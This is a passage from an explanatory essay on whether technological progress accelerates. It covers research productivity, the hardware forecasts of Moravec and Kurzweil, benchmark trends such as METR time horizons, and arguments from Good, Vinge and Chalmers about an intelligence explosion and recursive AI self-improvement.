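- **Exponential ageing.** Suppose instead that usefulness falls by a constant percentage with each newer invention. The singularity disappears, and the number of inventions eventually grows along a straight line.

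The second result follows from a short calculation. If an invention with *n* newer ones after it has a usefulness of *e*^(−γ*n*), the total usefulness of all inventions never exceeds 1/γ, however many there are. In the paper's example, γ is two in a million, so the total is never more than the equivalent of 500,000 usable inventions. A fixed number of usable inventions forms a fixed number of pairs, so the rate of invention is constant.

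This seems to contradict Cortês and colleagues, who found that losing old things hardly matters, but the two models assume different causes of loss. In the adjacent possible equation, a fixed share of things disappears at each step, so new combinations can outpace the losses. In Solé and colleagues' model, new inventions make old ones obsolete, so faster invention also means faster obsolescence. Which model is more realistic depends on the technology. Each generation of computer chips replaces the last, but engineers still use screws in many new machines.

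### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, provides a way to look for acceleration without fitting a curve to the distant past. It treats a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. If technology drives itself, each researcher should become more productive as knowledge accumulates, or at least no less so.

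"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) reports that research productivity, the progress made per researcher, fell in almost every area it examined. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. By the 2010s, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is evidence against reading Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns as a description of machines improving by themselves, because people maintained the trend by putting more and more work into it. Research productivity also fell in medicine and in work on crop yields.

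Bloom and colleagues estimated that, for the American economy as a whole, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Growth is the product of the two, so it slowed. At that rate of decline, research productivity halves about every 13 years, and the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growth steady.

These figures don't prove that good ideas are running out. Researchers may be duplicating one another's work, or firms may be spending more on defending their products than on improving them. The result also depends on measuring progress in percentages. If each researcher adds the same absolute amount to productivity every year, the percentage falls because the total is larger. Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity does grow roughly this way, with new ideas adding to existing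 knowledge rather than multiplying it. If he is right, research is in better shape than the figures suggest, but progress is even further from accelerating than it would be under exponential growth.

Growth can be hyperbolic even if ideas get harder to find. Suppose technology *A* grows at the rate *gR*/*A*^β, where *R* is the number of researchers and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *R* stays the same, growth slows. But if better technology leads to more researchers, so that *R* rises in proportion to *A*^*k*, then growth speeds up whenever *k* is greater than β. In Kremer's account, farming societies met this condition because extra food led to population growth. In rich countries, extra income no longer has that effect.

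Recent productivity figures show no general acceleration. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, but only about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. Since then it has grown by roughly 2% a year, close to the average since 1947. The United States is a better test than the world as a whole, because poorer countries can grow quickly by adopting what others have already invented.

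Productivity statistics can miss some progress, such as free services and better products, and a few technologies have improved far faster than the average. Still, these errors would have to grow every year to hide a continuing acceleration in overall progress. Progress probably did speed up, at least in outline, from the first farms to the 1960s, and this probably depended on a growing number of people to have ideas. The acceleration could resume if the supply of researchers grew in another way, for instance if machines could do the research and people could use the proceeds to build more of them.

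## Do trends in computing lead to human-level machines?

Economy-wide productivity figures can't show when machines might match people. Computing has improved much faster than the economy, and the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both used its record to forecast a date. Each estimated how many calculations a human brain performs per second, extended the trend in computing prices until a cheap computer could perform as many, and expected human-level ability to follow.

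### The brain as a computer

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, whose function is fairly well understood. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs that did something similar needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

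The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so scaling up by volume gives 100 million MIPS. This second step is much weaker than the first, because it assumes that the rest of the brain computes about as much per cubic centimetre as the retina. Four years earlier, *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) multiplied by only 10,000. Scaling by neuron count would lower the estimate even more, since by Moravec's own figures the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000.

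Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives an estimate of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second for the whole brain. Grace (2015) cites a still higher figure from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who estimated the computing power needed to simulate a brain's neurons firing.

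| Estimate | Calculations per second |
|---|---|
| Moravec's retina figure, scaled by neurons | 10^12 |
| Moravec, 1994 (his "human-scale" robot) | 3 × 10^13 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^18 |

Exponential growth makes the millionfold range in the table a less serious problem for the method. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a hundredfold error moves the date by ten years, and the whole range covers about thirty.

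The date also depends on the doubling time. Moravec reported that AI programs were running on about 500 MIPS by 1998, so they needed 200,000 times more computing power, or between 17 and 18 doublings. That would take until about 2016 if power doubled every year, 2024 if it doubled every 18 months and 2033 if it doubled every two years. He expected cheap enough machines in the 2020s. Grace reports that by 2009 he thought costs were falling more slowly and closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years, though she found hardware prices in line with his earlier forecast.

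Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue searched positions as fast as a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer could, which is one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that share, and a third or a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. The computing power needed to match a champion also evidently depends a great deal on the program. In 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with grandmaster-level play while searching fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million.

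### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's forecast is based on his law of accelerating returns. Any one computing technology follows an S-curve, which levels off as it nears its limits. This pushes engineers to find a replacement, which starts its own S-curve. For example, when they could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and still keep a vacuum inside, they turned to transistors. Kurzweil counts five such technologies in the twentieth century: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional chips to be the sixth.

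He also claimed that the growth rate itself was rising. He plotted 49 machines and found that computer speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. His explanation is that better computers help engineers design the next ones, while the industry also spends more on the work. If *W* is the knowledge of how to build computers, *N* is spending and *a* is a constant, then:

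d*W*/d*t* = *aNW*

With constant spending, knowledge grows exponentially. If spending itself grows exponentially at a rate *c*, from a starting value of 1, the solution is:

*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*a*/*c*)(*e*^(*ct*) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Unlike a hyperbola, it never becomes infinite. Kurzweil made a mistake in his derivation, so his final formula has only *t*² in the exponent and grows more slowly. The mistake doesn't affect his dates, because the curve he fitted to the data is a true double exponential.

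By that curve, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one brain around 2023 and of every human brain together around 2049. Kurzweil accepted that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and he expected scientists to get the software by copying the brain's design. In his talk *The Singularity* (2001), he predicted a complete map of the brain within 30 years and, shortly before mid-century, a "singularity" in which change would become too fast for unaided people to follow. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly said that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

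It is unclear how far the law extends. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil says that it "applies to all of technology". Yet in *One Half an Argument*, his reply to a critic published by Edge, he explains why transport had stopped getting faster by saying that it is "specifically the processing and movement of information" that grows exponentially. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* accuses him of cherry-picking by leaving out the many technologies that have not followed the law. A law limited to information is easier to defend, but it gives up the claim that every evolutionary process accelerates, which was his reason for expecting computing to accelerate.

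### Counting milestones since the big bang

Kurzweil supported the broad version with charts of milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet, which show the gaps between great events shrinking steadily. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected the data, became the charts' most persistent critic. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) explains that the charts had fewer than the 15 independent sources Kurzweil claimed. One list consisted of Modis's own guesses, another used dates he had supplied, and a third was an average of 13 of the others. Only the astronomer Carl Sagan's list covered the whole period with its own dates.

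Modis also objects to Kurzweil's talk of a "knee" in an exponential curve, the point where it seems to shoot upwards. An exponential grows at a constant percentage rate, so where the knee appears depends on the scale of the graph.

*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) suggests that milestones may crowd together near the present simply because people remember recent events better. Suppose someone lists five events from the last 10 years, five from the 90 years before that, and five from the 900 before that. The gaps between events will shrink towards the present even if history never sped up. Someone with the same habit in 1900 would have found the same crowding just before 1900. This is Modis's most damaging point, though he offers it as an afterthought, and it also applies to his own work.

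Modis used the milestones anyway to compare two forecasts. He assumed that every milestone is equally important, and defined the change each one brings as inversely proportional to the time until the next. An exponential fitted to these values put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with a new one every six days by 2022. An S-curve put the next in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. In a later abstract for *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis says that none of the three events the exponential predicted would happen by then took place.

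The S-curve's forecast wasn't much better than the exponential's. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. That was fourteen years later than the exponential predicted and ten years earlier than the S-curve predicted. He now expects the next milestone around 2050, based on new data that include 25 points supplied by ChatGPT and checked by him. The method has no independent measure of what counts as a milestone, so it can't show whether change is speeding up.

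Modis is right that no real process grows exponentially forever, but the early part of an S-curve looks the same whatever its ceiling. In a 2012 chapter, he estimated that internet use had already reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72% of the population, and would rise to only 33% in ten years outside the US and the European Union. More than 90% of Americans now use the internet, as do about three-quarters of people worldwide. We can know that a trend will level off without knowing whether it will do so before or after machines match people.

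### Does better hardware mean better software?

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), the computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier disputed a different step in the argument. He accepted that hardware was improving exponentially but argued that software followed "a reverse Moore's Law", becoming slower and more bloated as processors got faster. His example was a program for indexing the files on his laptop, which had taken about an hour ten years earlier but had to run overnight on a far faster machine.

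Lanier gave several reasons. Doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work. Different parts of a computer improve at different speeds, and the slowest limits the rest (disks had grown faster than the connections to them). Large programs also contain a lot of old code that doesn't fit well with the new, and software is "brittle", meaning it breaks before it bends. For machines to design their successors, someone would first have to write the program that started the process, and he saw no evidence that people could.

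Kurzweil replied that anyone who thought software had got worse should try doing a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He said programs responded slowly because users kept demanding more from them, and that complex software already landed aircraft reliably. His reply is fair for office software, but it doesn't show that anyone could program a mind.

Engineers didn't have to write the skills of today's language models line by line. They trained large networks of simulated neurons to predict text, and the training adjusted billions of internal numbers. Moravec had expected something similar, noting in the 1998 paper that computers with about 100 MIPS could already learn from examples better than programmers could adjust them by hand. Kurzweil was right that software would keep up, but the route he expected has progressed much more slowly. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of an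 adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons.

Training also made software progress easier to measure. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. Software therefore improved faster than hardware over that period. Lanier's complaint still applies to much conventional software, but it was a poor basis for predicting what computers would learn to do.

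### How the forecasts have fared

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. In October 2022 the chip company Nvidia began selling the RTX 4090, a graphics card, for $1,599. It performs about 83 trillion calculations a second at standard precision, or about 52 trillion per $1,000. That is roughly half of Moravec's estimate for the brain, reached near the start of the decade he named. At the lower precision that is good enough for many AI programs, the card runs about eight times faster, which puts it well above his estimate.

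Kurzweil's hardware forecast for 2023 was too high by a factor of nearly 400 at standard precision and almost 50 at lower precision. Some of the gap comes from a slowdown. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch studied 470 graphics cards released between 2006 and 2021 and found that calculations per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. For Kurzweil's forecast to hold, they had to double about every year, and then even faster. Computing kept getting cheaper, as he predicted, but the growth rate didn't keep rising.

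Kurzweil's other predictions have a mixed record. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and rated 86% of them correct or essentially correct. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, published an assessment of 105 predictions for 2019 from Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which volunteer judges rated more than half plainly false. An earlier panel that Armstrong organised gave the 2009 predictions a better score, but one still far below Kurzweil's own. Several of the failed predictions were early rather than wrong, such as his expectation that people would commonly talk to computers in ordinary language.

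The price of a home computer also mattered less than either man expected. Moravec had concluded that AI would have to wait for machines costing about $1,000, because no one would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that training its GPT-4 model cost more than $100 million. Companies can afford this because they train a model once and then serve millions of customers with it. Moravec had described the same arrangement, with big computers at the factory doing the learning and cheaper robots receiving copies.

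Epoch estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Cheaper chips account for a small part of this, since computing power per dollar grows by only about a third a year when it doubles every two and a half years. Most of the growth came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. People also kept Moore's law going by putting more resources into it.

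GPT-4 also allows a rough test of the idea that enough computing power produces human ability. Epoch estimates that its training took about 2 × 10^25 calculations. At Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, a brain would do about that many in its first 30 years. By Moravec's figure, GPT-4's training took about 200 times as many calculations as a brain would do in that time. GPT-4 could write essays and pass professional exams, but it was unreliable on computing tasks that take a skilled person more than a few minutes. Computing power alone was therefore not enough, at least for a model built that way.

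### Why chess was easier than the dishes

Moravec noticed early on that computers do well at tasks people find hard but struggle with those people find easy, a pattern now known as Moravec's paradox. By the 1960s, computers could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as a first-year university student. But when researchers attached cameras and mechanical arms to them, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. In 1994 a desk-sized computer could play chess at grandmaster level, yet no robot could see and grasp the pieces as well as an average person.

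His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have survived for hundreds of millions of years by seeing and moving better than their rivals, so we inherit brains that do both very well and without apparent effort. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. He argued that we do it badly, and didn't realise how badly until we had machines to compare ourselves with.

He therefore wanted to build robots in roughly the order in which animals evolved. He thought that the simplest industrial machines behaved like single-celled organisms and the best robots of 1994 like simple invertebrates. Four generations of general-purpose robots would follow.

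| Dates | Power (MIPS) | Animal equivalent | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Finding and handling everyday objects |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from reward and punishment |
| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Rehearsing actions in a simulated world |
| 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | Human | Reasoning |

Computing power grew on the schedule Moravec predicted, but the robots he predicted did not arrive on time. In a passage in Foresight Institute's *Early Retirement How Soon*, he rates the personal computers of 2008 as a match for the brain of a guppy, which puts them well past 1,000 MIPS. Yet the successful household robot of that decade was a vacuum cleaner that steered by bumping into furniture. He had expected reasoning to come last, but it came well before a robot that could tidy a kitchen.

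Some of the paradox has weakened since then. Computers now recognise faces and speech very well, and by 2026 driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities. Robots still handle objects poorly. At a contest in December 2025, AI programs controlled a simulated robot attempting 50 household chores. The winning entry scored 26%, with credit for partly finished chores, although people controlling the same simulated robot had completed all of them. In October 2025 the Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 home robot called Neo, to be delivered from 2026. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter watched it take five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher while an employee in a virtual reality headset controlled it. Since a person was doing the seeing and planning, much of the trouble must have been in the machine's hands and controls.

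The roboticist Ken Goldberg has offered another explanation for the paradox. He estimated in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that a person would need 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, while robots have far less recorded experience of handling objects. If he is right, robots are behind partly because nobody has had a reason to record how people do tasks such as loading a dishwasher, and companies can collect those recordings faster than evolution developed the skills. Moravec's explanation and Goldberg's are compatible, because people rarely write down skills they perform without thinking.

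### What machines can do in 2026

The research organisation METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. It times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs AI systems on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the system's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

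| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The Opus 4.6 value appears in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and the Mythos Preview value comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026).

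From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least 270-fold in three years, doubling every four and a half months or faster. In METR's January figures, the doubling time was 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days over the whole record since 2019. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using the tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The exact pace is uncertain, but the horizon is growing far faster than hardware prices are falling.

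METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the last row of the table is a lower bound. The tasks also have clear goals that a computer can check, unlike much of a professional's work.

A 50% success rate is also much lower than most employers would accept. In 2025 METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about an hour for 50% success but only 15 minutes for 80%, which corresponds to a β of about 1. If Mythos Preview had a curve of the same shape and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, it would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than ten minutes.

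The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of abilities. It combines results from many tests into one scale by jointly estimating how hard each test is and how capable each model is. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (Epoch AI) reports scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 and 142.3 for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, September 2026) reports 167 for OpenAI's newest flagship model. The best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and has since climbed steadily by 14 to 16 points a year.

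A steady rise on this index and a time horizon that keeps doubling can describe the same progress. The index has no natural unit, so the shape of its curve doesn't show whether progress is accelerating. It also has no mark for human ability, so individual tests are more useful for comparing machines with people.

In mathematics, machines now outperform almost everyone. Nearly all adults would fail to solve the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of research-level problems, and specialists would need a long time. When Epoch introduced this tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected version. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026).

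People still have an advantage on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules and goal the player has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of the games, but when the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions, and 99.9% with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in memory. The foundation considers the lower score the fair comparison with other models. The higher score suggests that much of the model's shortfall came from lacking a good way to keep track of the game.

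Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is harder to meet than either test, because "everything that any human being can do" includes physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher. Machines have improved quickly enough at written and mathematical problems that they could match people at many kinds of office work within three years. Building a robot with the manual skill of an ordinary adult by then would require much faster progress than robotics has made so far.

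## What happens when machines do the inventing?

In every trend so far, people chose the problems, tested the combinations and bought the chips, so progress depended on how many people were at work. Machines that could do research would make progress less dependent on that number, because a company can copy a program much faster than a country can raise and train a scientist. Each generation of programs might also build a better one.

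### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

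Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which describes today's AI systems fairly well. He thought it would probably arrive before the end of the twentieth century.

By Good's definition, the machine can design a better machine than any person could. The definition doesn't settle how much better the new machine would be or how long designing it would take, and Good passes over both questions when he writes "unquestionably". He also compares the machine with a single person, but no single person designs a modern computer. A machine that outdid every individual engineer could still fall behind a company that employs thousands of them, at least until the machine's owners could afford to run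 thousands of copies.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the idea its popular name. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the trend in computer hardware. He thought such intelligence might come from AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or improvements to the brain.

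Vinge expected rapid change by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die, while people can imagine what would happen and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would make the future as different from the human past as people are from other animals. He called this change a singularity because he thought nobody could foresee what would follow. The analogy makes a large jump believable, but it rests on only one earlier case.

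Vinge called a human-level mind running a million times faster only "weakly" superhuman, and he doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. He also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, hardware might be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Designers would then fail to automate their increasingly complex work, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s. Hardware has kept improving since, though more slowly than Kurzweil's forecast required.

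### The premise that carries the weight

The philosopher David Chalmers turned the argument into numbered premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

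1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his claim is much safer than Vinge's. Each line of his argument is also conditional on there being no "defeaters", which include disasters, a lack of interest in building such machines, and deliberate prevention. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained in a piece for IEET, a technology ethics institute, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, though the definitions depend on intelligence being something we can measure and compare across very different systems.

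Chalmers defends the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to copy, and that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Parents produce human-level intelligence by having children, but they can't improve that method to produce geniuses. Copying a brain more and more exactly wouldn't produce a smarter brain either. But programmers can usually improve a program or a learning method, so an AI built that way would probably have a better successor.

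The third premise requires a much stronger assumption. Chalmers identifies the "most crucial assumption" as the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who started the process. If instead a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Both sequences begin with a machine that is better than its makers at making machines, so building one doesn't tell us which sequence we are in.

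Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because small differences in ability can have large effects. For example, Turing helped bring about the computer, while an average person designed nothing comparable. But this is a single step by an exceptional man who relied on other people's mathematics and engineering, so it can't show that the steps stay large as the problems get harder. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, he expressed "a mild disappointment" that nobody had concentrated on the thesis.

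In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad calls the assumptions about growth scientifically implausible and argues that Chalmers does not overcome the case for doubt. Part of that case is the finding by Bloom and colleagues that research productivity has fallen in field after field. However, they studied human researchers, whose numbers don't rise automatically when their inventions improve.

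### A model of the loop

The earlier condition for accelerating growth applies here too, with machines in place of farming families. Suppose AI with ability *A* supplies research effort in proportion to *A*^*k*, while the effort needed for each further percentage gain rises in proportion to *A*^β. Then:

growth rate of *A* = *g* × *A*^(*k* − β)

Here *g* sets the starting pace. Each doubling of ability takes 2^(β − *k*) times as long as the one before, so the doublings get shorter if the ratio *k*/β is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. At exactly 1, growth is exponential.

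In both cases below, the first doubling of ability takes 12 months and β is 1, so each doubling requires twice as much research as the last. Each doubling triples the research effort in the accelerating case and raises it by 50% in the fading case.

| Doublings of ability | Accelerating case (*k*/β = 1.58) | Fading case (*k*/β = 0.58) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 20 months | 28 months |
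| 3 | 25 months | 49 months |
| 5 | 31 months | 9.6 years |
| 10 | 35 months | 50 years |

Ten doublings make the AI about a thousand times as capable. In the accelerating case this takes less than three years, and the formula reaches infinity after 36 months. In the fading case, progress never stops, but each doubling takes a third longer than the last. At the end of the first year, an observer could barely have told the two cases apart.

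Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calls the same ratio a "recursive reproduction number". It resembles the number epidemiologists use for a disease, which spreads when each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev also includes the share of each gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, so even excellent research would contribute little if nobody had time to check the results.

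Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that the loop sustains itself. A company that keeps adding chips and staff can improve its models quickly even if its ratio is well below 1. When the ratio first passes 1, the company may see nothing unusual for some time. The time needed to build each new model also limits the pace. If the ratio is 1.5 and a new model takes six months, an extra gain in research ability can grow by at most half in that time, however many chips the company buys.

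The ratio can also fall again. In Burtsev's example of a research method with a limit, further progress is five times as hard four-fifths of the way to that limit as it was at the start. A system that began with a ratio of 2.5 and kept the same feedback would have a ratio of 0.5 at that point, having accelerated for only part of the way. A new method could then move the limit.

Companies learn from one another too, so one company's ratio may be misleading. Suppose two laboratories each have a ratio of 0.7 on their own, and each also picks up 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Their combined ratio is 1.1, so improvements would build up across the industry even though neither laboratory could sustain them alone. The process would be emergent in the strict sense, and measurements inside a single company wouldn't detect it.

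### What the laboratories report

AI already does part of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available measurements. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the number of lines of code each of its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at making decisions in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time.

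The laboratories' tests of research skills give mixed results. Their models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, where the aim is to improve a measurable result, but the models solve few complex debugging problems. A laboratory needs both skills, so a system with only the first still leaves people plenty to do.

People also still have to check the machines' work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which states that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and a machine does it instantly, the project still takes 60% as long as before.

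These figures come from companies that sell the systems they are rating and need investors' confidence. The companies may also have reasons to understate the figures, since faster automation would invite stricter rules. Even accurate counts of tasks or lines of code would not measure how much that work improves the next model, which is what the loop depends on.

Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra describe four attempts at autonomous research in *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026). They found weaknesses in how the systems judged which ideas were worth pursuing and in how they carried them out. Four attempts are very few, however. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, though promising ideas can still fail when tested.

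### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate the deciding ratio. They call a loop self-sustaining if AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. They multiply three numbers:

- **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given ability, has roughly tripled each year. So has research effort. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives 1.
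- **The effect of efficiency on ability.** Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which corresponds to a value of 6.5 in their equation.
- **The effect of ability on research.** This is the extra research effort that each additional index point supplies, and nobody has measured it well.

The product exceeds 1 only if the third number is above 1/6.5, which means each point adds about 15% more research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

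For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful, and Opus 4.8. Anthropic staff have reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, though Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is probably too high. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The ratio is then about 0.56, close to the fading case in the table.

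This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an average over 16 points can hide a much larger effect in the last few, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is rising. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year. Using that figure in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the reported fourfold gain would then be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI says the share of its research compute that goes to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

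A research note for METR (2026) concludes that none of the reasons to expect the acceleration to fizzle out is overwhelming, and that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

### Objections to the explosion

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions and can't be measured on a single scale, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which most people couldn't do, but we don't consider squirrels smarter than people. Machines will likewise be better at some kinds of thinking and worse at others.

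Chalmers had answered a version of this objection in 2010, arguing that the loop needs only one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a second that we care about and that rises with it. Kelly's point still matters for whether the second ability would rise with the first. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the economy, and show that narrow abilities could accelerate without broad ones. Programs might become superb at tasks that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, while remaining mediocre at managing a hospital.

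Kelly also mocks "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone produces progress. However clever a machine is, it can't learn how human cells age without experiments, and cells take time to age. AI research has an advantage because its experiments run on computers, but they need a lot of computing power. By one estimate, 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a million automated researchers had to share the same chips, most of them would spend their time waiting. It's unclear whether better ideas can make up for fewer experiments. The one attempt to measure this that Cunningham and colleagues cite was inconclusive.

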